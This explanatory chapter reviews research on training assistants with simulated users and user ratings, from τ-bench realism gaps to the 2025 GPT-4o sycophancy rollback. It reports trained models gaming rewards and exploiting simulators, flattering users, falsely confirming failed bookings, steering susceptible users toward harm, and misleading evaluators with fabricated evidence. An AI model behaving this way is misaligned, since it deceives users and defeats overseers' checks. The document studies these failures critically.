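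The study probably misses some of the benefit of training on whole conversations. If one assistant asks a good question and the participant chooses that reply and answers it, both assistants see the answer and can use it equally well in the next turn. The study compares replies within this shared conversation, so it can't show which assistant would produce a better document or save its user more time if each had its own conversation.

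The human study also doesn't show that the fine-tuned simulator's whole advantage came from realistic follow-up messages, because that simulator used real opening messages and plain role-play did not. The study left out the two intermediate simulators. All four appear in a test on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations, each with a checklist for judging the assistant's next reply. Three language models not used in training judged which items each reply satisfied.

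| Simulator used in training | Checklist items satisfied | Wins against the original assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 51.1% | – |
| Plain role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% |

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator satisfied 7.9 percentage points more of the items than the one trained with the plain role-play simulator. Real openings alone account for 3.0 of these points. Personas add 1.1, but in a direct comparison the assistant trained with personas won only 51.0% of the time against the one trained with real openings, which could be chance. The remaining 3.8 points are the best estimate of what realistic follow-ups contribute.

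Each simulator was used in only one training run, so the confidence intervals don't include variation between runs. But Suh and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 1.5-billion-weight assistant and got the same ranking. The advantage over plain role-play was largest in creative writing (12.9 points), role-playing (11.8) and editing (10.2), with no clear difference in mathematics or coding. This makes sense if the training mostly improved how the assistant deals with users, since practising with a more realistic user wouldn't help a 3-billion-weight model solve problems that are too hard for it.

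### How much survives a change of simulator?

An assistant may do well with the simulator it was trained with because it has improved or because it has adapted to that simulator. Suh and colleagues tested this by pairing every assistant with every simulator. They added a second fine-tuned simulator, trained on later WildChat conversations with other OpenAI models, that had not been used to train any assistant. The rows below show the simulators used for testing, and the columns show how each assistant was trained.

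| Tested with | Original | Plain role-play | Real openings | Personas | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Only comparisons within a row are fair, because some simulators give higher scores than others. In the first row, the plain role-play assistant and the fine-tuned simulator's assistant score almost the same. In the last row, they are 9.8 points apart. A developer who tested only with plain role-play would conclude that the two assistants were about equally good, although people preferred one of them.

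The plain role-play assistant beats the original by 20.0 points with its own simulator, but by only about 12 with either fine-tuned simulator. Changing the simulator removes about 40% of the gain, whereas people saw no gain. Some of the remaining 12 points may come from overoptimisation against the judges, the same two models that supplied the reward in training. Overoptimisation can't be the whole explanation, because the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator had the same judges and people did prefer it. Still, the table is more useful for ranking assistants than for predicting how much difference people will notice.

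The difference also grows as a conversation goes on. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, scores fell in later turns for both assistants, but much faster for the one trained on role-play with real openings than for the one trained with the simulator. With a role-playing user, scores stayed roughly flat. Suh and colleagues compare this to the compounding errors of imitation learning, because an assistant trained only on orderly follow-up messages has had no practice with confusing ones.

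Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulated user, and its results complicate the case for simulators. They cut off real WildChat conversations after a user message, had the assistant write the next reply, and used the same judges to reward only that reply. On WildBench, this assistant beat each of the three role-play assistants 57% to 63% of the time and roughly tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3% of the time.

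WildBench suits that method because it also tests a single reply to a fixed real conversation, so it can't reward a question that only helps later. When simulators played the user, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher, but human raters never compared the two assistants. On this evidence, exposure to real users' words matters at least as much as training on whole conversations, and role-play provides only the whole conversations.

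### Larger simulators

A stronger chat model writes better, but it doesn't necessarily play a more convincing user, because most users don't write like a chat model. Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind their best role-playing simulator, which used personas, with newer models of 14 and 32 billion weights. The resulting assistants beat the original on WildBench 60.0% and 63.3% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the assistant from the earlier simulator, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

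Larger fine-tuned simulators did produce better assistants. Assistants trained with simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion weights beat the original assistant 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger model learns the distribution of real messages better, and the larger simulators predicted held-out user messages more accurately. However, prediction improved mostly between 7 and 14 billion weights, while the assistant improved almost entirely between 14 and 32 billion. Prediction loss is therefore a poor guide to how useful a simulator will be, just as an assistant's own loss can be a poor guide to how well it writes. The human study did not include any of these variants.

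### Why did CollabLLM's users see an improvement?

CollabLLM also trained its assistant with a role-playing simulator, and in its study of 201 people the assistant earned higher ratings and shortened sessions. Suh and colleagues borrowed CollabLLM's role-playing prompt, its helpfulness criteria and much of its study design, but the assistant they trained with role-play did no better with people than the original assistant. They describe earlier work, including CollabLLM, as testing assistants with the same simulators used to train them. That description omits CollabLLM's human study, so the conflicting results still need an explanation.

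The two experiments differ in many ways:

| | CollabLLM | Plain role-play assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Size of assistant | 8 billion weights | 3 billion weights |
| Training tasks | Writing documents that have a reference version | Open-ended requests based on WildChat |
| Reward | Similarity to the reference, minus a penalty for length, plus a judge's score | Judges' helpfulness score only |
| How replies get credit | Simulated continuations of each reply | One score for the whole conversation |
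| Baselines | Original model, and the same model prompted to ask questions | Original model |
| Human ratings | Scores from 1 to 10 after using one assistant | A choice between two replies at every turn |

The difference in rewards seems the most promising explanation. CollabLLM's reward depends on a detailed document that the assistant can't see, so a question that uncovers one of its details raises the reward. A short summary of the goal leaves less to discover. CollabLLM was also penalized for long messages, while Suh's assistants were not. Some participants in the Suh study preferred the original assistant because it was concise, and some found the role-play assistant stiff and full of bullet points. But neither project varied these features one at a time, so this is a guess. The larger assistant or the different way of rating could equally be responsible.

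The two results may also conflict less than they appear to. The share of participants who rated their document 9 or 10 was 17.6 percentage points higher with CollabLLM than with its original model. If we count only whether a rating reached 9 and split ties equally, a random CollabLLM user gives a better rating than a random user of the original model about 59% of the time. With roughly 60 people in each group, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 68%. The conversion is crude because it compares different people's ratings with one person's choices, but a true preference of 53% would fit both studies.

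### Simulated customers are easier to serve

Developers also use simulators to test finished systems, and an unrealistic simulated user can make an assistant look better than it is. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026) measured this on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop. The agent can look up and change records, and has to follow company policy. Normally a language model plays the customer from written instructions. Zhou and colleagues gave the same instructions to 31 language models and to 451 people, who together covered each of 165 tasks three times. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

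The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer than with people. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which simulated customers volunteer more information, stay polite and rarely push back.

In one retail task, the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if the customer had it, the order number. The human customer typed the name and postcode, gave an account name when the first attempt failed, and later said they didn't know which order was involved. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, said straight away that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29.0% of human messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

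To compare the simulators, Zhou and colleagues built the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and is the plain average of six scores. Four of them describe behaviour: style of communication, how the customer gives out information, how they express uncertainty and ask for clarification, and how they react to trouble. Each combines several simple measurements. If a measurement is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

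100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H),

which is 100 when they are equal. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression such as "please", against 15.3% of people's, so this measurement scores 100 × 30.6/64.3, or about 48.

The fifth score compares the agent's success rate with the simulator to its success rate with people. Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks into five levels of difficulty, found the difference between the two rates at each level, averaged the differences, and subtracted the result from 1. The sixth score compares the simulator's answers to a survey about the agent with people's answers.

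| | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Success rates | Survey | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (best simulator) | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| UserLM-8B (fine-tuned on user messages) | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |

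As in Suh's experiment, more capable models were not reliably better at simulating users. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro only 61.7, although newer GPT models did tend to score higher. Zhou and colleagues also tried a more detailed prompt on 50 tasks, telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The model became more like people in being less polite and revealing less at the start, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, compared with 7% under the ordinary prompt and 6% for people.

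A single average can hide what a developer needs to know. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an index of only 60.3, yet it matched people's success rates as closely as one group of people matched another. It might be a better choice than DeepSeek-V3.1 for estimating how often an agent will succeed, though probably not for training an assistant to cope with curt customers.

### When the customer and the database disagree

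τ-bench gives a reward of 1 if the final database matches the expected one, and 0 otherwise. Zhou and colleagues compared this with what the human customers reported afterwards. Customers judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful. They judged 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be failures or only partial successes. The automatic reward therefore gives very little information about whether the customer thought the agent had succeeded. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall performance were also almost the same for both rewards.

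Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success. If company policy forbids a refund, an agent that refuses leaves the database in the correct state, but the customer doesn't get the refund. Of the conversations that customers said had failed because of policy, 81% had a reward of 1. Requiring an exact match can also reject a different but acceptable solution.

The customers' verdicts are also an imperfect measure of the user objective. A passenger can be satisfied with a chat that booked the wrong flight and find out only at the airport. These participants were also playing a part, so they had nothing at stake. An automatic check is better at catching the wrong flight, but only the customer knows whether the exchange was exhausting.

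Replacing the customer's ratings with a language model's created a different error. GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded, but far more generous about the experience. It overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale, and overall performance by 18%. Training an agent on these ratings would reward it for qualities that customers did not see.

Zhou and colleagues list several limits. All the participants lived in the United States, and 89% had English as their main language. Each task had only three human conversations, and only one agent talked with human customers. Their word counts are approximate because the score for reactions to trouble counts signs of annoyance anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent made a mistake. Other researchers have found faults in τ-bench's tasks and rewards, which could change the exact success rates,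 although people and simulators faced the same faulty tasks.

A language model screened the human conversations and kept only those in which the participant had played the part and answered the survey with reasonable care. In a check against a researcher's decisions, it rejected 6 of 40 acceptable conversations and accepted 2 of 11 poor ones. Real customers aren't screened this way, so if the model was more likely to remove careless or impatient participants, the true difference between people and simulators is larger than the one reported.

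### Exploiting the simulator

*Simulator hacking* means raising the reward in ways that work on the simulated user but not on real ones. On τ-bench, for example, the simulator's prompt contains the complete task, so an agent might learn to open by asking the customer to repeat every instruction they have received. The simulator might list them all, and the agent would then make the right changes. The same request would confuse a real customer, who has no such list.

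A stricter reward does not necessarily prevent this. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, warn that when a language model awards the reward, agents can learn to write convincing conversations without making the correct change to the database. They generated 20,000 tasks with known final states and based the reward on the state of the database. Success on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, rose from 40.7% for the base model to 79.5% for their trained 32-billion-parameter model. This reward protects against agents that only sound convincing, but it would not catch the agent in the example above, because that agent leaves the database in the correct state.

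Suh's table is consistent with simulator hacking but doesn't establish it. Suh and colleagues suggest that their role-play assistants trained with too narrow a range of users and also adapted to quirks of the simulator. If the gains came only from exploiting those quirks, they should disappear with a different user, yet the plain role-play assistant kept about 12 of its 20 points. Too little variety in training seems the simpler explanation for most of the drop. Detecting hacking would require reading the conversations, or changing the suspected quirk and seeing whether the reward falls.

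Fine-tuning on real messages doesn't remove the danger. The fine-tuned simulator learned by next-token prediction on conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it has the exposure bias described earlier for text generators. As training changes the assistant, the simulator has to respond to replies unlike any in its own training data. The simulator sometimes repeated its previous message, and Suh and colleagues had to make it try again. Training could push the assistant towards conversations in which the simulator behaves unrealistically and the judges give high scores.

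The assistant gained 21.6 points with the simulator it was trained with and 21.7 with a second fine-tuned simulator that was new to it, so it does not seem to rely on peculiarities of one simulator. But both simulators were made with the same recipe and may share weaknesses. Both also start each conversation with a summary of the user's goal, which a language model wrote after reading the whole original conversation. The woman who discovers that she wants 400 words only after reading 900 would therefore be simulated as a user who knew this from the start.

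### Does a more realistic simulator train a better assistant?

Zhou's results appear to contradict Suh's. UserLM-8B, like Suh's simulator, was fine-tuned on WildChat, but it scored well below the best general-purpose models on the User-Sim Index. It put nearly twice as many identifiers, such as order numbers, into each message as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. Three other models that their developers had specialised for human-like behaviour or role-play also scored below the leaders, and the agent succeeded less often with all four than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to difficulty in following complicated instructions, not to realism.

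A τ-bench customer must follow a detailed brief, while a WildChat user has a loose aim and types whatever comes to mind, so Suh and colleagues expect a simulator trained on WildChat to do badly on τ-bench. The measures also differ. Zhou and colleagues measured how closely simulators resemble people, and did not train an assistant with them.

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulators with real WildChat users on coding and writing. A language model described how the user behaved in each conversation, such as how they made requests and gave feedback. The researchers grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters and measured the difference between the proportions of real and simulated users in each, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the proportions are identical.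 This can reveal a simulator that writes believable messages but always plays the same type of user.

The divergence between two groups of real users was 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The lowest divergence for any single simulator was 0.246 on coding (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 0.411 on writing (UserLM-8B). UserLM-8B had an advantage because its training data overlapped with the test conversations. HumanLM-opinion, another specialised model, almost tied for first place on coding but came last of 31 on Zhou's index. A simulator's realism evidently depends on the task and the measure.

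Mehri and colleagues then tried mixing two simulators by choosing one at random for each conversation. Suppose half of all users are curt and half are chatty, and one simulator is always curt and the other always chatty. Each simulator alone misses half the population, but an equal mixture gets the proportions right. Mixing wouldn't help if both simulators were always chatty.

The results followed this pattern on a smaller scale. On coding, mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced the divergence from 0.246 to 0.226, about a tenth of the way to the level of real users. On writing, mixing GPT-5.4 with UserLM-8B reduced it from 0.411 to 0.401. A mixture of two similar simulators, Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5, was worse than Gemma alone. Mixing also can't add behaviour that every simulator lacks. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed terse, businesslike users and added greetings and enthusiastic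 thanks that real users rarely offered.

Some of the measured divergence may come from a difference in the assistants. The real users talked to OpenAI's models of 2023 and 2024, while the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a newer model. People correct an assistant more often when it makes more mistakes, so even a perfect simulator of a WildChat user might behave differently with a better assistant.

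Mehri and colleagues measured how close their mixtures came to real behaviour, but did not train assistants with them and test those assistants with people. Among the simulators discussed here, only Suh's plain role-play and fine-tuned versions and the one used to train CollabLLM have been tested that way. Suh and colleagues also examined whether easier measures of realism could replace this test. Matching the length and meaning of real messages and the point at which users stop was generally associated with better assistants on WildBench, while matching word length or capital letters was not. Role-playing simulators almost never ended a conversation when the real user had, so an assistant trained with them gets little practice with users who leave.

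## What happens when users' own approval is the reward?

A developer with millions of users can collect their feedback instead of simulating it. Chat services put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, and although most people ignore them, the rest provide many free ratings. Each rating comes from the person who has the goal, so no labeller or simulator has to guess what she meant. But the reward then depends on her opinion of the reply when she clicks, and the reply may turn out to be more or less valuable to her than she thought.

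### Approval, use, success and hindsight

A user can approve of a reply in the moment, keep using the assistant, succeed at her task, or judge the conversation well later, once she knows what came of it. The reply that does best on one of these may not do best on another, though all four could be called "satisfaction". The following case extends one from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024). A woman asks an assistant to book the last flight on Friday evening, because her sister is getting married on Saturday morning. The booking tool returns an error, which she cannot see. The table gives invented results for four possible replies, assuming the airline later cancels the evening flight.

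| Reply | Rating at once (0–10) | Visits in the next week | Requested ticket bought | Rating after the wedding (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that the flight is booked | 9 | 1 | No | 0 |
| Says fares may fall and offers to check every morning | 6 | 6 | No | 2 |
| Asks for her card details again and books the flight | 7 | 2 | Yes | 4 |
| Admits the error and urges her to take an afternoon flight instead | 4 | 1 | No | 9 |

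A different response scores best in each column. The false confirmation gets the best immediate rating because it appears to give her what she asked for with no further trouble. The real booking does what she requested, but she misses the ceremony. The warning annoys her at first because an afternoon flight means leaving work early, but she is grateful for it on Saturday.

The last column is closest to V, though it depends partly on luck. If the evening flight had left on time, she might have thought the warning fussy. Luck averages out over many users, but a single rating made in hindsight can be low even when the advice was good.

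Developers mostly see the first two columns. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes testing new models on a small number of users and looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between two replies, and how much they use the product. Measuring task success requires a separate check, like the database comparison in τ-bench, and someone would have to contact the woman after the wedding to learn her final verdict.

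### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

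OpenAI published two explanations within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, longer account explained that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to the model's memory of past conversations and to its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

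Changes to a reward that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the main reward prefers an honest reply to a flattering one by 0.3, and two new signals each prefer the flattering reply by 0.2. Adding either signal alone leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.1, but adding both puts it behind by 0.1, so training makes flattery more likely.

None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on those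 ratings will also do well in a trial that counts them.

The episode shows that user approval can rise, or at least hold up, while a model gets worse in a way serious enough for its developer to withdraw it. It is not a clean test of training on user feedback, because OpenAI changed several things at once, published no weights or scores, and called its explanation an early assessment.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would revise how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether that reduces sycophancy depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction, since a user could be satisfied for months with an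 assistant that flatters her.

### Do people prefer an assistant that takes their side?

The best evidence on this comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorse what a user has done or plans to do. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had voted that every writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

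The paper's best-known figure is that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, which seems to mean 49 percentage points. For general requests for advice, the charts show each model's difference from a human rate of 39%. The average difference is 48, which would put the models' rate at about 87%. These rates exclude replies that took no clear side. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions produced a reply that counted.

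Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a quarrel and read a reply that either affirmed them or did not. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with an affirming or non-affirming assistant. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends, on scales from 1 to 7.

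In the live experiment, people who talked with the affirming assistant considered themselves about 25% more in the right, or roughly one point, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. Whether the tone was warm or neutral made no significant difference to either outcome, nor did telling people that the reply came from a person instead of a machine.

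Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies about 9% higher in quality, in both the live experiment and the imagined quarrels reported in the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues. They also trusted the affirming model more and were more willing to use it again. The first two columns in the flight example agree here, so a developer who added return visits to the reward would probably strengthen the incentive to flatter.

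The harm is less certain than the preference. The live experiment compared two assistants only with each other, and it measured what participants intended to do, not whether they apologized. Nobody had voted on the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have been in the right. In those cases, the other assistant could have misled them.

### When does training amplify agreement?

Even if people like agreement, training on their judgements need not make a model more sycophantic, because they also like correct answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when such training does increase sycophancy. The paper considers prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and counts a reply as sycophantic if it endorses that belief. Training maximises the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the reference policy.

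Let A be 1 for a reply that agrees with the user and 0 for one that corrects her, and let w = exp(r/λ), where r is the reply's reward. The best policy is again the reference policy reweighted by w, so the share of agreeing replies is E[A] before training and E[A w]/E[w] afterwards, where the averages run over replies from the reference policy. The difference is

E[A w]/E[w] − E[A] = Cov(A, w)/E[w].

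Training amplifies sycophancy on a prompt if this covariance is positive, which happens exactly when w is higher on average for agreeing replies than for correcting ones.

Suppose 30% of the reference policy's replies agree with the user and the rest correct the user, all agreeing replies score 1.2, all corrections score 1.0, and λ is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by e², which raises the share of agreeing replies from 30% to 76%. Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly vanishes when the reference policy almost always gives the same kind of reply. That holds only for moderate training. If 1% of replies agree at the start, the share rises to 7% with λ at 0.1 but to 36% with λ at 0.05.

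When training is weak (λ is large), only average rewards matter, and sycophancy grows if agreeing replies have the higher average. When training is strong (λ is small), a few high-scoring replies can determine whether sycophancy grows. Suppose 30% of replies agree with the user at the start. Corrections all score 0.1, while 99% of agreeing replies score 0 and the remaining 1% score 1. Corrections have the higher average, so training with λ = 1 makes agreement slightly rarer. With λ = 0.1, agreement rises to 97%. A developer could therefore see sycophancy fall early in training and rise later.

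The reward's bias toward agreement comes from the people who compared the replies. Shapira and colleagues measure these people's bias as the average log-odds that they prefer the agreeing reply, taken over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting reply. If the Bradley-Terry model describes people's choices correctly, the learned reward is higher for agreeing replies on average exactly when this number is positive. The number can be negative even when people prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose people prefer each of nine agreeing replies to any correction 60% of the time, but a tenth is so absurd that they prefer it only 1% of the time. They then prefer agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the learned reward is slightly higher for corrections on average.

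Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are the reason, the bias should be greatest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it. If they are right, users' thumbs-ups are more biased towards agreement than hired labellers' comparisons.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of every agreeing reply to a prompt with a false belief. The penalty is

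max( 0, λ log( m₁/m₀ ) ),

where m₁ and m₀ are the average values of w for agreeing and correcting replies. In the example with scores of 1.2 and 1.0, it is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which cancels the difference in reward and keeps the share of agreeing replies at 30%. Among all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy, this one is the closest, in KL divergence, to what ordinary training would have produced. In practice a developer would use one penalty for all such prompts.

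This doesn't remove sycophancy that the reference policy already had. It also requires programs that can detect when a response agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. Agreement is often implicit, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector could exploit its mistakes. Detecting when the user is wrong may be even harder, because some questions, such as who was at fault in a quarrel, have no answer that a program can look up.

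To measure how often real reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers added a cue, such as a user's tentative wrong answer, to factual questions. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the best-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

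The second result is not very surprising, because the same kind of score both sorted the prompts and chose the replies. The first is more informative, although the replies came from explicit instructions to agree or correct, not from a policy's ordinary behaviour. The first result also means that these reward models favoured the corrective reply on most prompts, so the paper's title is true of some prompts and false of others. The model was more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it, which suggests that the prompts where the reward favours agreement can outweigh the rest. The researchers left testing their proposed correction to future work.

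### Two users in a hundred

Unlike a hired labeller, who is anonymous to the model, a user reveals a good deal about herself in the conversation, so a policy can learn to treat different users differently. Williams and colleagues tested what happens when only some users reward harmful replies. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with prior safety training, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. After each round, the updated model held new conversations and received new feedback.

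In the conversations, users asked for therapy-like support, help with a booking, advice on whether to do something harmful, or opinions on politics. When every simulated user gave feedback that the model could exploit, the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and it learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

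The researchers then reduced the share of therapy users who rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour to 2%. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while still giving the other users appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not say that the users were gullible, as long as something else distinguished them.

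Reward maximisation explains why a small minority of susceptible users is enough for a model to learn harmful replies. Suppose ordinary users rate sound advice 0.8 and encouragement 0, while the susceptible 2% rate sound advice 0.5 and encouragement 1. Giving everyone sound advice earns 0.794 on average, while encouraging only the susceptible users earns 0.804. The gain is only 0.01, but no loss offsets it, because the other 98% never see the harmful replies. For the same reason, a developer who watches average ratings would notice little change.

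Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. After training with 2% susceptible users, the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped. In the booking task, though, the trained model stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by bringing up the weather.

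Williams and colleagues got all their feedback from language models they had instructed to reward certain replies, and they acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many real users would reward such replies, or how strongly. It shows what training can do if such users exist and the model can recognise them. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations has more information for recognising them. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

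### Approval from people who cannot check

In the booking example, the woman approves of the false confirmation because she can't see the error. The same could happen with any answer that takes more time or skill to check than the user has. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, and had paid evaluators judge answers from before and after training. Evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. For the questions, the researchers tried a reward model built for that task and a general one trained on people's choices between chatbots. For the programs, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests.

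Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but evaluators approved of more answers, and they accepted wrong ones much more often.

| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

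After training, the models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing fabricated evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll), a later reanalysis, casts doubt on how this came about. It found that the training program had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models had not seen the stories at all, so they could only favour arguments that sounded good, and the policy had no way to learn the right answers. When the reanalysis gave the full stories to both the policy and the reward models and used a newer language model, accuracy in the general-reward setting rose from 49% to 72% during training, with no sign of reward hacking.

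The rerun covered only that setting and did not repeat the human study. With the newer model and the stories cut again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text may not fully explain it. The programming task had a milder version of the fault, with about a third of the prompts cut short.

The original results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training with labellers, who normally see the material they are judging. They may be better evidence about users, because the reward model in the story task had to judge an argument without the facts behind it, as does anyone who asks an assistant about a contract she hasn't read. The evaluators had the stories but could not have read them properly in the three minutes they were given, since a typical story ran to about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly a quarter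 of an hour to read.

### Is it paternalistic to overrule a thumbs-up?

If users' approval doesn't settle what is good for them, someone else has to decide, and there are serious objections to that. One is that approval contains information nobody else has. The woman with the newsletter can tell at a glance that a draft is too sugary for her ward, which a developer's rubric written in advance wouldn't catch. OpenAI considers the thumbs-down signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Without such signals, developers would have to rely on labellers and simulators, and would learn less about what users want.

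The other objection is that people are entitled to make up their own minds. Suppose a man has decided to leave a secure job to paint and asks for help with his resignation letter. He would give a thumbs-up to a reply that helps and wishes him luck, and a thumbs-down to one that questions his decision. A developer who trains the model to question it, in the name of the man's real interests, is replacing the man's values with the developer's. Someone who has just lost an argument may also reasonably want comfort, knowing it is only comfort. Cheng and colleagues compared the models with Reddit users and advice columnists, but caution that those judgements probably reflect American norms and don't define how a model should behave.

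These objections are much weaker when approval depends on a mistake about the facts. Counting the false booking as a failure doesn't override the woman's values, because she would withdraw her thumbs-up as soon as she learned the truth. The same is true of a program that passes a quick test and then loses her data. The man with the resignation letter knows what he is doing, and any disagreement with him is about how to live. Many requests for advice fall between these cases. A man who asks for encouragement to have a drink knows what he is asking for, but he may have told the same assistant last week that he wanted to stop drinking.

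When Williams and colleagues let their trained models write out their reasoning before replying, the models almost always justified their harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. So a model's own view of what is good for the user doesn't settle whether a reply is harmful.

OpenAI responded partly by giving users more control, including a choice of several default personalities, arguing that no single default can suit its 500 million weekly users. This deals well with differences in taste. But choosing a friendly tone doesn't mean agreeing to be misled, so it does less for someone who picks the agreeable personality and then relies on it for facts.

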